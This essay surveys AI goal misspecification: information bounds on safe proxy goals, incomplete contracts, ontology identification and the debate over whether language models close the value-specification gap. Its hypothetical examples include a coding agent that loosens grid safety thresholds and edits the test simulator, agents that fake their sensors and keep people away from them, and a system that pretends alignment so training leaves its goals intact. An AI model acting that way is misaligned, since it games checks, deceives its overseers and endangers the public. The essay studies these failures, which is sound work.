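One of the paper's examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy goal rewards it for keeping outages low and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce shutdowns and modifies the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. These changes raise its score but also increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could forbid both tricks if they thought of them, but they would also have to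 anticipate every other trick.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value is the highest average true utility a designer could expect from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or people's values. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, would fall over and lie there. A coding agent that acted at random would get almost no changes accepted, and the grid would keep working as it does under human management.

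The primordial value is what a designer could expect from a highly capable agent whose goal contained no information about people's values. If a superintelligent robot maximised the output of an untrained network that turned camera images into scores, it might rearrange the world to produce some meaningless image, which would be much worse than if it just lay on the floor. A catastrophe is any result in which average true utility is below a chosen threshold between the two baselines.

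Theorem 1 gives the least information that the proxy can contain if the agent is to reach the threshold:

I ≥ (1 ÷ p) × D(v ‖ b)

D(v ‖ b) = v log₂(v ÷ b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v) ÷ (1 − b))

I is the mutual information between the proxy and true utility, or how much information the proxy contains about people's values. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The threshold is v, and the baseline b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of true utility around it, which allows for outcomes with negative utility. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures the information needed to raise the average result from b to v.

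The remaining quantity, p, measures attainability. Each outcome has a best chance that any policy can give it, averaged over all the environments that might be the real one. The highest of these averages is p.

A simplified case shows why the formula multiplies the two factors. Suppose 1 percent of outcomes are safe, with a utility of 1, and the rest have a utility of 0. The outcomes fall at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. Since the designer doesn't know which one, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome highest in about half of the groups to reach a threshold of 0.5. Raising the success rate in one group from 1 percent to 50 percent takes about 2.3 bits, and each group needs its own choice, so the proxy takes about 2.3 million bits in total.

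### Putting numbers into the bound

The total in this case is 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes. The inputs are invented, and the paper doesn't calculate the bound for any particular values. 0.3 megabytes is tiny compared with the terabytes of text developers use to train language models. It would be harder to supply if people had to do so by choosing between pairs of outcomes. Each choice provides at most one bit, so they would need to make at least 2.3 million choices, which would be expensive but possible.

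The bound reaches an impractical size only if the baseline or the attainability is much lower. These figures also use a threshold of 0.5.

| Baseline b | Attainability p | KL term, in bits | Least information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | one in a million | 2.3 | 0.3 megabytes |
| one in a trillion | one in a million | 18.9 | 2.4 megabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a billion | 2.3 | 290 megabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a quadrillion | 2.3 | 290 terabytes |

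Lowering the baseline raises the KL term only slightly, because the term depends on the baseline's logarithm. Marklund and colleagues nevertheless suggest that this factor could be enormous. In the grid example, they estimate that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that a contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. For the KL term to reach one terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would need nearly five trillion zeros between the decimal point and its first nonzero digit.

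A baseline that low is plausible only if almost every detail of a history matters. A full description of everything the coding agent will see may take a terabyte, but the KL term measures only the information needed to find some safe history. A designer would not need to specify timestamps or the wording of error messages, because these could vary in countless ways without making the grid any less safe.

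Very low attainability is much more plausible. If an outcome includes the results of 40 fair coin tosses, no policy has more than about one chance in a trillion of producing that exact outcome. The weather and a power grid's customers produce far more than 40 unpredictable events, so the attainability of any complete history is close to zero. With attainability this low, the bound soon exceeds anything a designer could provide.

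But this result depends on the theorem's assumption that the utilities of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, knowing that one history is good doesn't help predict the value of a history that differs from it by a single coin toss, so the designer has to provide information about each set of circumstances separately. People's preferences are much more regular. Someone who wants the hospitals to have power wants this however the coins land, and one sentence can express that preference for trillions of histories.

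Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation, and their Theorem 2 partly addresses it. They divide the outcomes into cells, so that outcomes in the same cell have the same utility and the utilities of different cells are independent. The bound keeps its form, but p is now an agent's best chance of landing anywhere in a given cell. A large cell can be far easier to reach than any single outcome inside it.

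They argue that generalising in this way would probably not help much. In an environment without randomness, if the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, reaching the cell is exactly as hard as reaching one of its outcomes, so the attainability factor stays in the millions or billions.

However, outcomes of equal value often can't be attained together. If the first coin lands heads, the agent can't attain any history that records tails, although many of those histories would have been just as good. Suppose one cell contains all the histories in which the grid runs safely, and a capable agent could run it safely however the coins landed. The attainability of that cell is 1, and the bound falls from hundreds of gigabytes to 2.3 bits.

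That case is as artificial as the opposite one, since it assumes that people's preferences about the future depend on only a few categories that everyone knows in advance. Yudkowsky's examples suggest otherwise, and a capable system could bring about futures so unfamiliar that people's past judgements would be a poor guide to them. A low bound also doesn't mean that so little information would be enough. The theorems support only the claim that a safe goal needs a great deal of information if people would make many unrelated judgements about the futures a system might reach. They don't establish how many such judgements there are.

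The theorems also assume that the designer specifies the goal once, before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect the burden to be lighter if the designer can correct the goal later, or if the agent can ask questions and learn from its surroundings what people want. (Their Goldilocks' Law offers a different way out, which is to limit the agent's capabilities.)

### Incomplete contracts

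People often give each other incomplete instructions, and the results are mostly fine. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a buyer who agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday. The agreement doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten, even though it looks complete. Economists and legal scholars have recognised for decades that complete contracts are usually impossible. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify everything the parties care about. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

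Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers of AI systems face much the same obstacles, so misspecified goals are routine and largely unavoidable. Partly repairing a goal by adding the omitted attributes that are easiest to measure can also make matters worse for the rest. Holmström and Milgrom showed that workers rewarded for what is easy to measure neglect what is hard to measure, so a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward them for test scores. Similarly, designers of a self-driving car may have to reward speed less than they could if they want the car to cooperate with other drivers, because cooperation is hard to reward reliably.

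They argue that incomplete contracts are workable because of the laws and customs around them. Their example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases will still walk around it. The contract has an implied term against breaking things, and if the worker ignores it, she may have to pay for the damage, lose her job or her reputation, or feel ashamed. Courts and customs supply many such terms, and both parties know this when they make the agreement.

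Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will have to draw on these outside norms as well. They consider writing the norms into the system as impossible as writing a complete contract, so they want AI systems to be able to work out what a community would require in a new case, as the worker does. Breaking the vase, for example, might be acceptable if the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, but not if the patients believe that the vase is sacred and that breaking it would anger the gods.

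The example of contracts is a good answer to the idea that a safe goal must list everything people value, but it doesn't show that the information is unnecessary. Contracts can be short because the law, a shared language and a lifetime of upbringing provide the rest. Designers might not have to supply that information, though, since a goal could refer to existing norms. The theorems on information exclude this possibility because they assume that all the proxy's information about people's values comes from the designer.

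The comparison with human workers is less reassuring about motivation. The worker avoids breaking the vase partly because other people can punish her and partly because she would feel bad about it, but an AI system might have neither reason. A careless worker can also do only limited damage before someone steps in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat systems that could resist changes to their goals as a separate and more speculative problem. They suggest that people might have to compensate such a system for giving up its old goal, much as one party to a contract pays the other to accept new terms.

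A goal that refers to outside norms can also fail as Hibbard's did. Suppose designers tell a system to act so that a court would rule in its favour. They mean a fair court that knows all the facts, but if their definition covers any favourable ruling, the system could satisfy it by deceiving the judge.

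## Finding human concepts in a physical model of the world

In the examples of Hibbard's happiness recogniser and the favourable court ruling, the wording of the goal covered more than its designers meant. A goal can also go wrong when its wording is exact. People state goals in human terms, such as "diamond" or "person", but an AI system ranks outcomes by inspecting its world-model, which may contain nothing that corresponds to those terms. The kinds of things that make up a world-model are called its ontology. Finding what the goal refers to in the model is called ontology identification, and it becomes a problem when the model's ontology differs from the one people used to state the goal.

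### The diamond maximiser

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, posed the problem of describing a program that, given vast computing power, would create about as much diamond as is physically possible. He chose diamond because it has a precise physical definition, so one can work on the problem without first settling what makes a life go well. *Ontology identification problem*, another Arbital page, measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms that are covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

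In the page's example, programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. They build a system that represents the world as a collection of atoms. Each atom is a record with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The goal can then be a short program that adds one point for every type-6 record whose list contains exactly four other type-6 records. As long as the model keeps this form, the program gives the right score to every future the system considers.

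Suppose the system studies physics and learns that atoms have nuclei of protons and neutrons, and that quantum mechanics describes the world better than the old model. It switches to a model of quantum fields, which contains no type-6 records. The scoring program still runs, but it finds nothing to count and returns a score of zero, even though the world has as many diamonds as before.

A chemist could repair the goal by having the program count a nucleus with six protons and its electrons as a carbon atom, and a sharing of electrons as a bond. Arbital calls this kind of repair utility rebinding and says that nobody has proposed even a candidate formula for doing it in general. The repair is easy for a chemist, who already knows which part of the new theory corresponds to the old term, but the programmers had to write the goal before anyone made the discovery. Designers today know about quantum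 fields, but physicists have known about them for less than a century, and something else may underlie them.

### What carbon is and where the model stores it

Arbital distinguishes two kinds of ignorance that can make the scoring program fail. Designers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, which the page calls an unknown substrate. Or they may know exactly what diamonds are but not how to find them in the system's model, which it calls an unknown representation.

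An unknown representation can make the scoring program fail even without new physics. A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² carbon atoms, so no real system would keep a record for each. Suppose the system stores each crystal as a single record with a material and a mass, for efficiency. Its beliefs about diamonds haven't changed, but the scoring program again counts zero. According to Arbital, we should expect such changes long before a system discovers new physics. A realistic system would also describe the world at several levels at once, representing an aeroplane by its wings for aerodynamics and using atoms only for chemistry.

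Designers may be unable to read a model that a system has learned for itself. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is an extreme case. It considers every computer program that might be producing its sensory input and favours the ones that have predicted that input correctly. The designers know that such a program's output is a prediction of the signal from the agent's webcam, but they have no general way to interpret the steps that produce it. In one of Arbital's examples, a program makes its predictions by simulating a universe where a superintelligent civilisation evolves and works out what the webcam will show next. To count the diamonds in the real world, the scoring program would have to find the concept of diamond in the thoughts of those simulated beings.

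Designers could instead restrict the system to models they can read. Arbital suggests a language of causes and effects with a list of categories, so that "diamond" might be category 803,844. The scoring program would search the list for a category that fits a description, such as "things bound to four similar things", and repeat the search whenever the model changed.

This would help with an unknown representation, but the description still has to pick out the right category. The atoms in a silicon crystal also have four similar neighbours. A more detailed description, requiring six protons, six neutrons and six electrons, excludes silicon, but it also excludes carbon-13 and carbon-14, which have extra neutrons but form the same chemical bonds.

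### When the term matches nothing, or the wrong thing

If "carbon atom" matches nothing in the new model, every state gets the same score. All actions then have the same expected utility, so the goal gives the system no reason to choose one action over another.

That conclusion holds only if the system is certain of the new physics. Let p be the probability it gives to the world being made of quantum fields, where its score is some constant c whatever it does. If its actions don't affect p, the expected utility of an action a is

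EU(a) = p × c + (1 − p) × EU(a | atoms are basic)

The first term is the same for every action, so the choice depends entirely on the second, and the system acts as if it had ruled out the physics it considers almost certain. If p is 0.999999, making 10 diamonds instead of 9 in a world of basic atoms raises the expected total by only a millionth of a diamond, but a maximiser still chooses the plan that would make 10.

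Arbital describes a version of AIXI that can consider only universes of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest explanation is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. Arbital says it isn't obvious what behaviour this would lead to. But the agent would be indifferent to everything around it, because it believes none of it contains real carbon. If it thought that more energy or computing power might help it influence the outer universe, it would have the same reason to take them as the indifferent agent in the regional model, so it could disrupt our world even though its goal refers to nothing in it.

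A wrong match still gives the system a clear goal. Suppose the search for things bound to four similar things picks out silicon crystals as well as diamonds. Earth's crust contains far more silicon than carbon, so the maximiser would put all its skill into making mostly silicon crystals. It might wear out the world's existing diamonds as cutting tools if that sped up the work.

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, reports an informal ranking of such failures by the researcher Stuart Armstrong.

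| What the change of ontology does | Danger, according to Armstrong |
|---|---|
| Makes the world incomprehensible to the system | None |
| Scrambles the goal so that the system can't affect its score | Low |
| Scrambles the goal, but the system can still affect its score | Very high |
| Adds a lot of noise to the original goal | Maximal |
| Adds a little noise to the original goal | High |

Armstrong ranked a noisy version of the original goal above a scrambled one because people would find it harder to detect. The ratings are his own judgements, not results from a model, and "None" looks too low for a system that loses its grasp of the world while running a power grid. The middle of the table is more convincing. A system with a completely scrambled goal would probably behave strangely enough for someone to notice, whereas one with a partly correct goal could pass its tests and fail later.

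### De Blanc's method for translating a goal

Designers can't foresee every change in a system's model of the world, so they might give it a general procedure for translating its goal into a new model. De Blanc (2011) proposed one in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He uses "ontological crisis" to mean that an agent adopts a new ontology in which its original goal may not be well defined. In his example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of moving atoms, and then adopts a quantum model that may not mention atoms.

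His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action x, and the world moves from its previous state to a new one with a probability given by that action's matrix, Tˣ. The agent then receives a sensor reading that depends on the new state, and a matrix A lists the probability of each reading in each state. The agent's actions and sensors stay the same when its model changes.

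The agent's utility function U assigns a value to each state of the old model. De Blanc looks for a map φ that gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state is then the average of U over that distribution. For example, if φ gives a new state equal probabilities of matching an old state with utility 1 and an old state with utility 0, the new state's utility is 0.5.

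To find φ, the method also uses a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse. A good pair of maps lets each model stand in for the other. The agent could translate a new state into old terms, use the old model to predict what an action would do, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, the method minimises

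Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D adds up the KL divergences between matching columns of two matrices. (The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's description in words, because the matrices in those terms of his printed formula don't fit together.)

De Blanc tested this on an agent that initially believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program searched for the best maps from random starting values, but it often stopped at local optima, which small changes couldn't improve but larger ones could. The best of ten runs gave this translation.

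| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The fifth square now has a utility of 1 and the others have 0, so the agent still heads for the right end. The method also gives reasonable results for a goal that values every step to the right. If the old squares were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be worth about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

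The translation loses some information. If the agent converts one of the old middle squares into new terms and back, it recovers the same square about 85 percent of the time. If it converts the middle one of the five new squares into old terms and back, it recovers that square only 28 percent of the time. De Blanc describes the round trips in both directions as close to perfect, which overstates the accuracy for the new middle square. The loss does no harm here because the goal concerns only the right end, but it would matter to an agent whose goal was to stand in the exact middle.

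De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method doesn't cover an agent that gets new sensors, models whose time steps differ in length, or models with continuous states. It also requires someone to write the original utility function by hand in an ontology that people understand.

Another weakness is that the method can't reveal that an old category was a mistake, because it translates every new state into some mixture of old states. Pärnpuu imagines a medieval builder who wants a machine to eradicate disease and gives it a model in which witches cause disease. If the machine's goal were to reduce the number of witches, a map that preserved predictions as well as possible might identify witches with whoever was most often near the sick, such as healers. The machine would then have a reason to get rid of healers, although the right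 response would be to drop the category of witches and return to the aim of eradicating disease.

### Goals defined by sensor readings

Designers could try to avoid translation by defining the goal in terms of the system's sensor readings, which keep the same form whatever the system learns about physics. AIXI, for example, maximises the values that arrive through a reward channel. A diamond maximiser's goal could assign a high score to camera images of diamonds.

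An agent with this goal gains by controlling the camera. Arbital predicts that AIXI would build something to seize its webcam and show it pictures of diamonds. In the paperclip version in Petersen's *Machines learning values* (2020), the system tapes a high-resolution photograph in front of its camera. A system that understood its own design could instead feed the digital image directly into the circuits behind the camera. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which electric current stimulated the reward centres of mouse brains.

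Suppose the agent earns a point for every day on which the camera's image shows a room full of diamonds, and making that many diamonds would take a year. Over ten years, making them would earn nine years' worth of points, while taping up a photograph of such a room could earn ten. Someone could then take the photograph down. Even if that is very unlikely, the agent has a reason to make it less likely, perhaps by keeping people away from the camera permanently, just as the broom has a reason to keep adding water to a full cauldron.

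De Blanc rejects goals defined by sensor readings because builders want changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. He would rather put the desired changes directly into the utility function, which requires finding them in the agent's model. Defining the goal by sensor readings avoids this problem of ontology identification, but the agent then pursues certain readings instead of real diamonds.

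Other designs estimate the state of the world from the readings and then score the estimate. Taping a photograph to the camera doesn't raise the score if the system recognises the image as a photograph. Petersen cites Everitt and Hutter's comparison to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user pleasant delusions for life. An agent that maximises rewarding inputs would enter the machine, but an agent that scores states of the world would generally not.

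Petersen suspects that these designs will bring the problem back in another form. No system can track every particle, so it has to learn which features of the world to represent, and its goals help determine which features are relevant. He argues that a system can easily slip from learning abstractions that help it reach its goals to learning abstractions that make the goals look achieved. How serious this is depends on how the system chooses its abstractions. If it keeps the ones that best predict future readings, it should discard an inaccurate one that makes its goals look achieved, but it may keep that abstraction if it selects for high scores.

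Petersen proposes rewarding a system for several different signals that are hard to fake together. A paperclip maker could get rewards for seeing paperclips, for feeling wire enter its intake, and for the tinkling sound of clips landing on a pile. Together these signals would be better evidence of actual paperclips than any one of them. He compares this to evolution, which made food, sex and caring for the young rewarding, and so led enough people to reproduce. He acknowledges that the comparison also shows the proposal's weakness, because people have found ways to enjoy the rewards without reproducing. Adding signals makes deception harder, but a system that can control all of its sensors still has a reason to fake them.

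### Persons, harm and flourishing

A chemist can define diamond in one line, but the concepts that matter most to people can't be defined so briefly, partly because many different physical arrangements can satisfy them. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, and Pärnpuu explains it using Jerry Fodor's discussion of pain. A person and a chimpanzee can both be in pain though their brains differ, and one person's brain can produce the same kind of pain through different patterns of activity. A scoring program that searched for one physical pattern would therefore miss most pain.

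Some concepts also depend on circumstances. A surgeon and an attacker may make the same cut, and whether it counts as harm depends on consent, purpose and what would have happened otherwise. In many Western cultures a raised middle finger is an insult, and Pärnpuu notes that elsewhere a raised thumb or an open palm conveys the same disrespect. The system's model would also have to represent what the people involved believe and expect, because even a complete description of the hand would not settle what the gesture means.

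It can be unclear how much of an agent's surroundings its goal should cover. Pärnpuu describes an agent that does errands, such as driving people to work, and chooses them by how much they improve the economy around it. If the agent learns astrophysics and starts to judge its errands on a cosmic scale, they will seem worthless, so it should ignore the rest of the universe when it plans its day. But a language program that learned to read only letters and then discovers punctuation should use it, because "You know what this is?" and "You know what, this is…" differ in meaning. In both cases the model has grown, and whether the addition should count depends only on the purpose of the goal.

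Most of these concepts have vague boundaries that shift over time. Suppose a medical system must keep as many humans healthy as possible, and its designers define a human by DNA, body parts and a normal range of temperatures. The definition might work until people have artificial limbs and computer chips in their brains. A patient with both might not fit it, and could be harmed in surgery as a result. Pärnpuu also points out that in some societies a few centuries ago, "person" did not include enslaved people. A machine that followed that usage would be a disaster by present standards, and future generations may find similar errors in present usage.

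Flourishing is even harder because its parts can conflict. Petersen tells the story of Howard Raiffa, an expert on decision theory who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. The comparison below uses scores that Petersen made up for three of the things Raiffa might have cared about.

| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
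|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

Someone could agree with every score and still not know which life would be better, because the scores don't determine their weights. Petersen takes people's worry over such choices as evidence that some answers are better than others. Even if he is right, a designer who wrote "flourishing" into a goal would not have specified the answer.

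### Three ways to say what a term refers to

According to the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, a theory reduces to a more basic one when its laws follow from the basic theory together with definitions, called bridge laws, that link the two theories' terms. For example, the molecular theory of heat links temperature to the motion of molecules, so a goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees can be restated as a goal about that motion by substituting one term for the other. Pärnpuu considers this the easiest kind of ontology identification.

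Multiple realisation makes reduction much harder, since no single bridge law covers every form that pain can take. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend raised another obstacle when he argued that a new general theory can replace the old one's concepts instead of refining them. Newton and Einstein both explain the motion of the planets, but they mean different things by "mass". Pärnpuu regards such cases as the hardest because more data won't supply a translation. That seems too pessimistic for everyday goals. Newton's and Einstein's figures for the mass of a cart moving at walking pace differ by about one part in 10¹⁷, so a machine that has to deliver a cart of coal can use either concept.

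A functional definition identifies something by what it does. Pain, roughly, is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature pull away. This definition allows for multiple realisation, because creatures with different kinds of brain can all be in pain, but functional definitions can leave open what a brain state represents. Petersen discusses a frog that snaps at a small metal ball flying past. The frog's brain may have been tracking flies, food or small dark moving spots, and its behaviour fits all three. The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that such questions have a definite answer, though he thought that richer senses and more flexible behaviour would narrow the options. For instance, if the frog snapped only when it also detected warmth, "small dark moving spot" would no longer be enough to explain its behaviour.

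Definitions based only on outward behaviour are weaker. An actor can fake every sign of pain, and a paralysed patient may be in pain but unable to show it. Under such a definition, a system could fully achieve the goal of reducing pain by suppressing its signs.

People can also define a word by pointing at examples, so that "diamond" means whatever has the same underlying nature as these stones. This explains how jewellers could talk about diamonds before anyone knew about carbon, and why learning that diamonds are carbon did not change what the word meant. Arbital suggests that a machine could similarly treat diamonds as whatever caused the images that people labelled "diamond". But the lamp, the camera and the photographer also helped cause each image, so the machine needs some other way to tell which cause people meant.

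Examples work less well for "person", because the persons in the examples share several properties. Suppose everything labelled a person has human DNA and a conscious mind, while everything labelled a non-person has neither. Four definitions fit the labels: having the DNA, having the mind, having both, and having at least one of them. These definitions differ on whether a conscious machine or a flask of human cells is a person. If a system adopted the DNA definition and had to maximise the number of persons, it could mass-produce flasks of human cells.

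Measurement can establish what carbon consists of, and better tools for reading a world-model can show where the model represents carbon, but neither can establish whether carbon-14 should count towards the goal. Arbital compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees, whose brains resemble ours but have smaller frontal cortexes. We could know every relevant fact about chimpanzee brains and still disagree about the answer. Redefining "person" in terms of brain regions or mental abilities would decide the matter, so translating a goal into a new ontology can involve a moral choice.

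A system can look for the answer in what people say and do, which Pärnpuu considers the main evidence about such concepts. But people often fall short of their own standards. In wartime, for example, they may give less weight to civilian lives, and a powerful system that copied them could do far more damage than they do. If the system instead followed an idealised version of the concept, it might produce results that nobody recognised as good.

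The system could also ask its programmers about unclear cases, but first it has to find them in its model of the world. If the goal defines them as arrangements of carbon atoms, a change in the system's model of physics could leave it without anyone to ask. Arbital suggests that programmers might be easier to find than most things, since they are the agents that caused the system's code to exist.

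### Why people's values survived changes in physics

Our theories of physics have changed greatly, but parents did not stop loving their children when physicists replaced solid atoms with quantum fields. Pärnpuu argues that the human brain can find human concepts in a physical model in a wide variety of circumstances, so there is no reason to think an artificial system could not.

People's values survived changes in physics largely because nobody had defined them in terms of atoms. A parent recognises a child by face, voice and shared history, and quantum mechanics didn't change any of these. An AI system could likewise keep everyday objects in its model of the world, define its goal in terms of them, and add new physics underneath. On this view, the diamond maximiser has trouble partly because its designers defined its goal in terms of what they took to be the basic parts of the world.

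A commenter on the Arbital page similarly objected that the problem was an artefact of the diamond example, which is so simple that it tempts people to write the definition by hand. The commenter thought this approach would not work for real values, and argued that whatever process first taught a system what a programmer is should also be able to identify one under a new theory. The commenter still considered it a real problem to get agents to care about things in the world and not just their perceptions. The objection is persuasive against definitions written in terms of atoms. How far it helps with learned goals depends on whether learning produces concepts like ours. That is the hope behind the natural abstractions hypothesis, and it is a question for research on neural networks.

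The human record is also less reassuring when a value depended on the part of the world-model that changed. The Alignment Forum's *ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that many of her goals no longer make sense. Pärnpuu describes a Christian who, after losing her faith, might keep helping the poor because she now values the common good, but may no longer have a reason to go to church every Sunday. Arbital gives a milder example, in which some people despair on hearing that reality is only atoms and the void. They can't find love or free will among the atoms, much as the scoring program can't find carbon among the quantum fields.

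These cases show that people can keep their values when their picture of the world changes, but not that they will all reinterpret those values in the same way. Two people who lose the same faith may disagree afterwards about abortion or the treatment of animals, though both have reinterpreted their old values sincerely. They can argue, and neither can usually impose an answer on the whole world. De Blanc proposed studying how people reinterpret their values so that machines could do something similar. A machine that accurately copied this process could still reach an interpretation its designers would reject, and if it was a powerful maximiser, it would act on that interpretation everywhere it could.

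## Whether learned concepts close the gap

Large language models learn what "diamond", "harm" and "person" mean from human-written text, without a programmer defining the words in terms of atoms. This supports the strongest modern objection to the argument from misspecification. If a system already has human concepts, its designers can state a goal in those concepts without listing everything people value or translating the goal into physics.

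### Barnett's case

Matthew Barnett (2023) set out this objection at length in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. (He is not the Barnett who wrote with Gillen about hard tasks.) He was answering Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had long argued that value identification, which means giving a machine a function that separates valuable outcomes from worthless ones, would be hard. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, you wish for your mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and a wish-granting device throws her out of it. The wish left out her health, among many other things.

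GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Barnett wrote, usually did what its users meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett's point was that anyone could also ask it whether an outcome was good and read the answer, whereas a system could understand people perfectly and still lie about what it knew or say nothing. He expected later models, able to handle images as well as text, to judge outcomes about as reliably as an average person. Their answers could then serve as the function that MIRI had thought would be so hard to write.

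If the goal could refer to a trained model's outputs, designers would have to supply much less. They would write a line of code, and the training text would provide the rest. The theorems of Marklund and colleagues exclude this possibility.

Barnett separated specifying a good function from getting a system to pursue it, and argued that language models had made the specification look easier than MIRI expected. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

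### Knowing what people value and being moved by it

Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted a superintelligence could predict what people approve of. He thought the hard part was getting a chosen thing into a system's preferences, and that the complexity of human values makes this harder because there is more to put in. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need bearings, but improving them should not make anyone much more hopeful that it will work.

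Bensinger explained why preferences might be harder to instil than beliefs. A system with false beliefs about chemistry will make mistakes, and correcting those beliefs will tend to improve its reasoning elsewhere, but nothing similar corrects its preferences. Suppose developers want a system to maximise diamond, but it ends up wanting to calculate digits of pi and believes that making diamonds for now will help it do so. It behaves like the system they wanted, so nothing in training selects against it.

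One commenter objected that developers decide what training punishes, so they can use it to correct bad preferences as well as false beliefs. For example, a model that has learned never to lie will lose points for refusing to lie when a lie would save someone from murderers, and further training can refine the rule. This is a good answer for behaviour that developers can observe and grade, but it doesn't help with Bensinger's diamond maker, which earns full marks on every example as long as pretending serves its goal.

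Other commenters questioned whether anyone could tell that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own, since nobody understood the inside of the model well enough and a network need not keep predictions and preferences separate. One of them thought it more useful to ask whether, even if current models do care about what people want, they will still care when they are more capable, face unfamiliar situations and search much harder for high-scoring plans.

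Soares argues that a system could know whom to call when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre without knowing which futures are worth creating. People's quick approval or disapproval covers situations they can picture, but a powerful optimiser would look for high scores far outside them. Soares thinks the best approach is probably to specify people's values indirectly, for instance by telling a system to do whatever careful people would endorse after long reflection. But he warns against using a language model's representation of people in place of the people themselves, because small errors in how it represents their reflection could compound into very different conclusions.

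Another reply to Barnett was that a short program can also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and nobody thinks this solves alignment. The comparison shows that access to good advice does not give a system a reason to follow it. It is unfair in one respect, because a stranger on the phone lacks context and is far too slow to consult about every decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decisions.

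### What the older texts claimed

The dispute was partly about history, and the original texts support each side in part. Soares did not base the danger on machines misunderstanding people, as his comparison with contraceptives shows. But in his 2015 paper he also called it "difficult if not impossible" to specify by hand what a system should value. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* likewise states that systems would have to learn what to value because beneficial behaviour is difficult to specify.

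Both claims appear in Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, about Hibbard's plan to train a machine to recognise happiness. Yudkowsky argues that the real problem is communicating the boundaries of a category such as "good". There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Any set of labelled photographs fits a vast number of these sortings. Some count a microscopic smiley face as a smile and others don't, and which one the system learns depends on how it generalises.

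People have not yet drawn some of the boundaries that a machine would need to learn. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman at the centre of a long dispute over whether to withdraw her life support. A machine could not learn the answer from labelled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, because nobody labelling them would have had to consider such a case.

Yudkowsky then supposes that Hibbard succeeds and the machine's concept of a smile exactly matches Hibbard's. While the machine is weak, it produces smiles by pleasing its programmers. Once it is powerful enough, it removes people's faces, wires them into permanent smiles and makes copies. So in 2008 Yudkowsky thought that the concept was hard to convey and that conveying it perfectly would not be enough.

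Hibbard objected in *Reply to AIRisk* that even simple neural networks can learn to distinguish tiny smiley faces from human faces. Language models are evidence for this, since they make the distinction without being trained specifically to do so. The number of ways a network could classify things turned out to be a poor guide to which one it learns.

MIRI's researchers also expected language understanding to arrive much later than it did. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised another writer's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If the two abilities had arrived almost together, there would have been no time to use machines' understanding of language to make that control safe. Bensinger acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected machines to become so good at language so early.

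Barnett is therefore right that MIRI treated specification as a serious problem in itself and that it now looks easier. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger are also right that their case never depended on machines failing to understand people. About a year later, Barnett put his main point more simply, saying that many people around 2015 had imagined a system that would rigidly follow a flawed instruction to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually act on what the user meant. The story of the cauldron and the broom therefore doesn't describe how such models take instructions, but this doesn't settle what goals training gives them.

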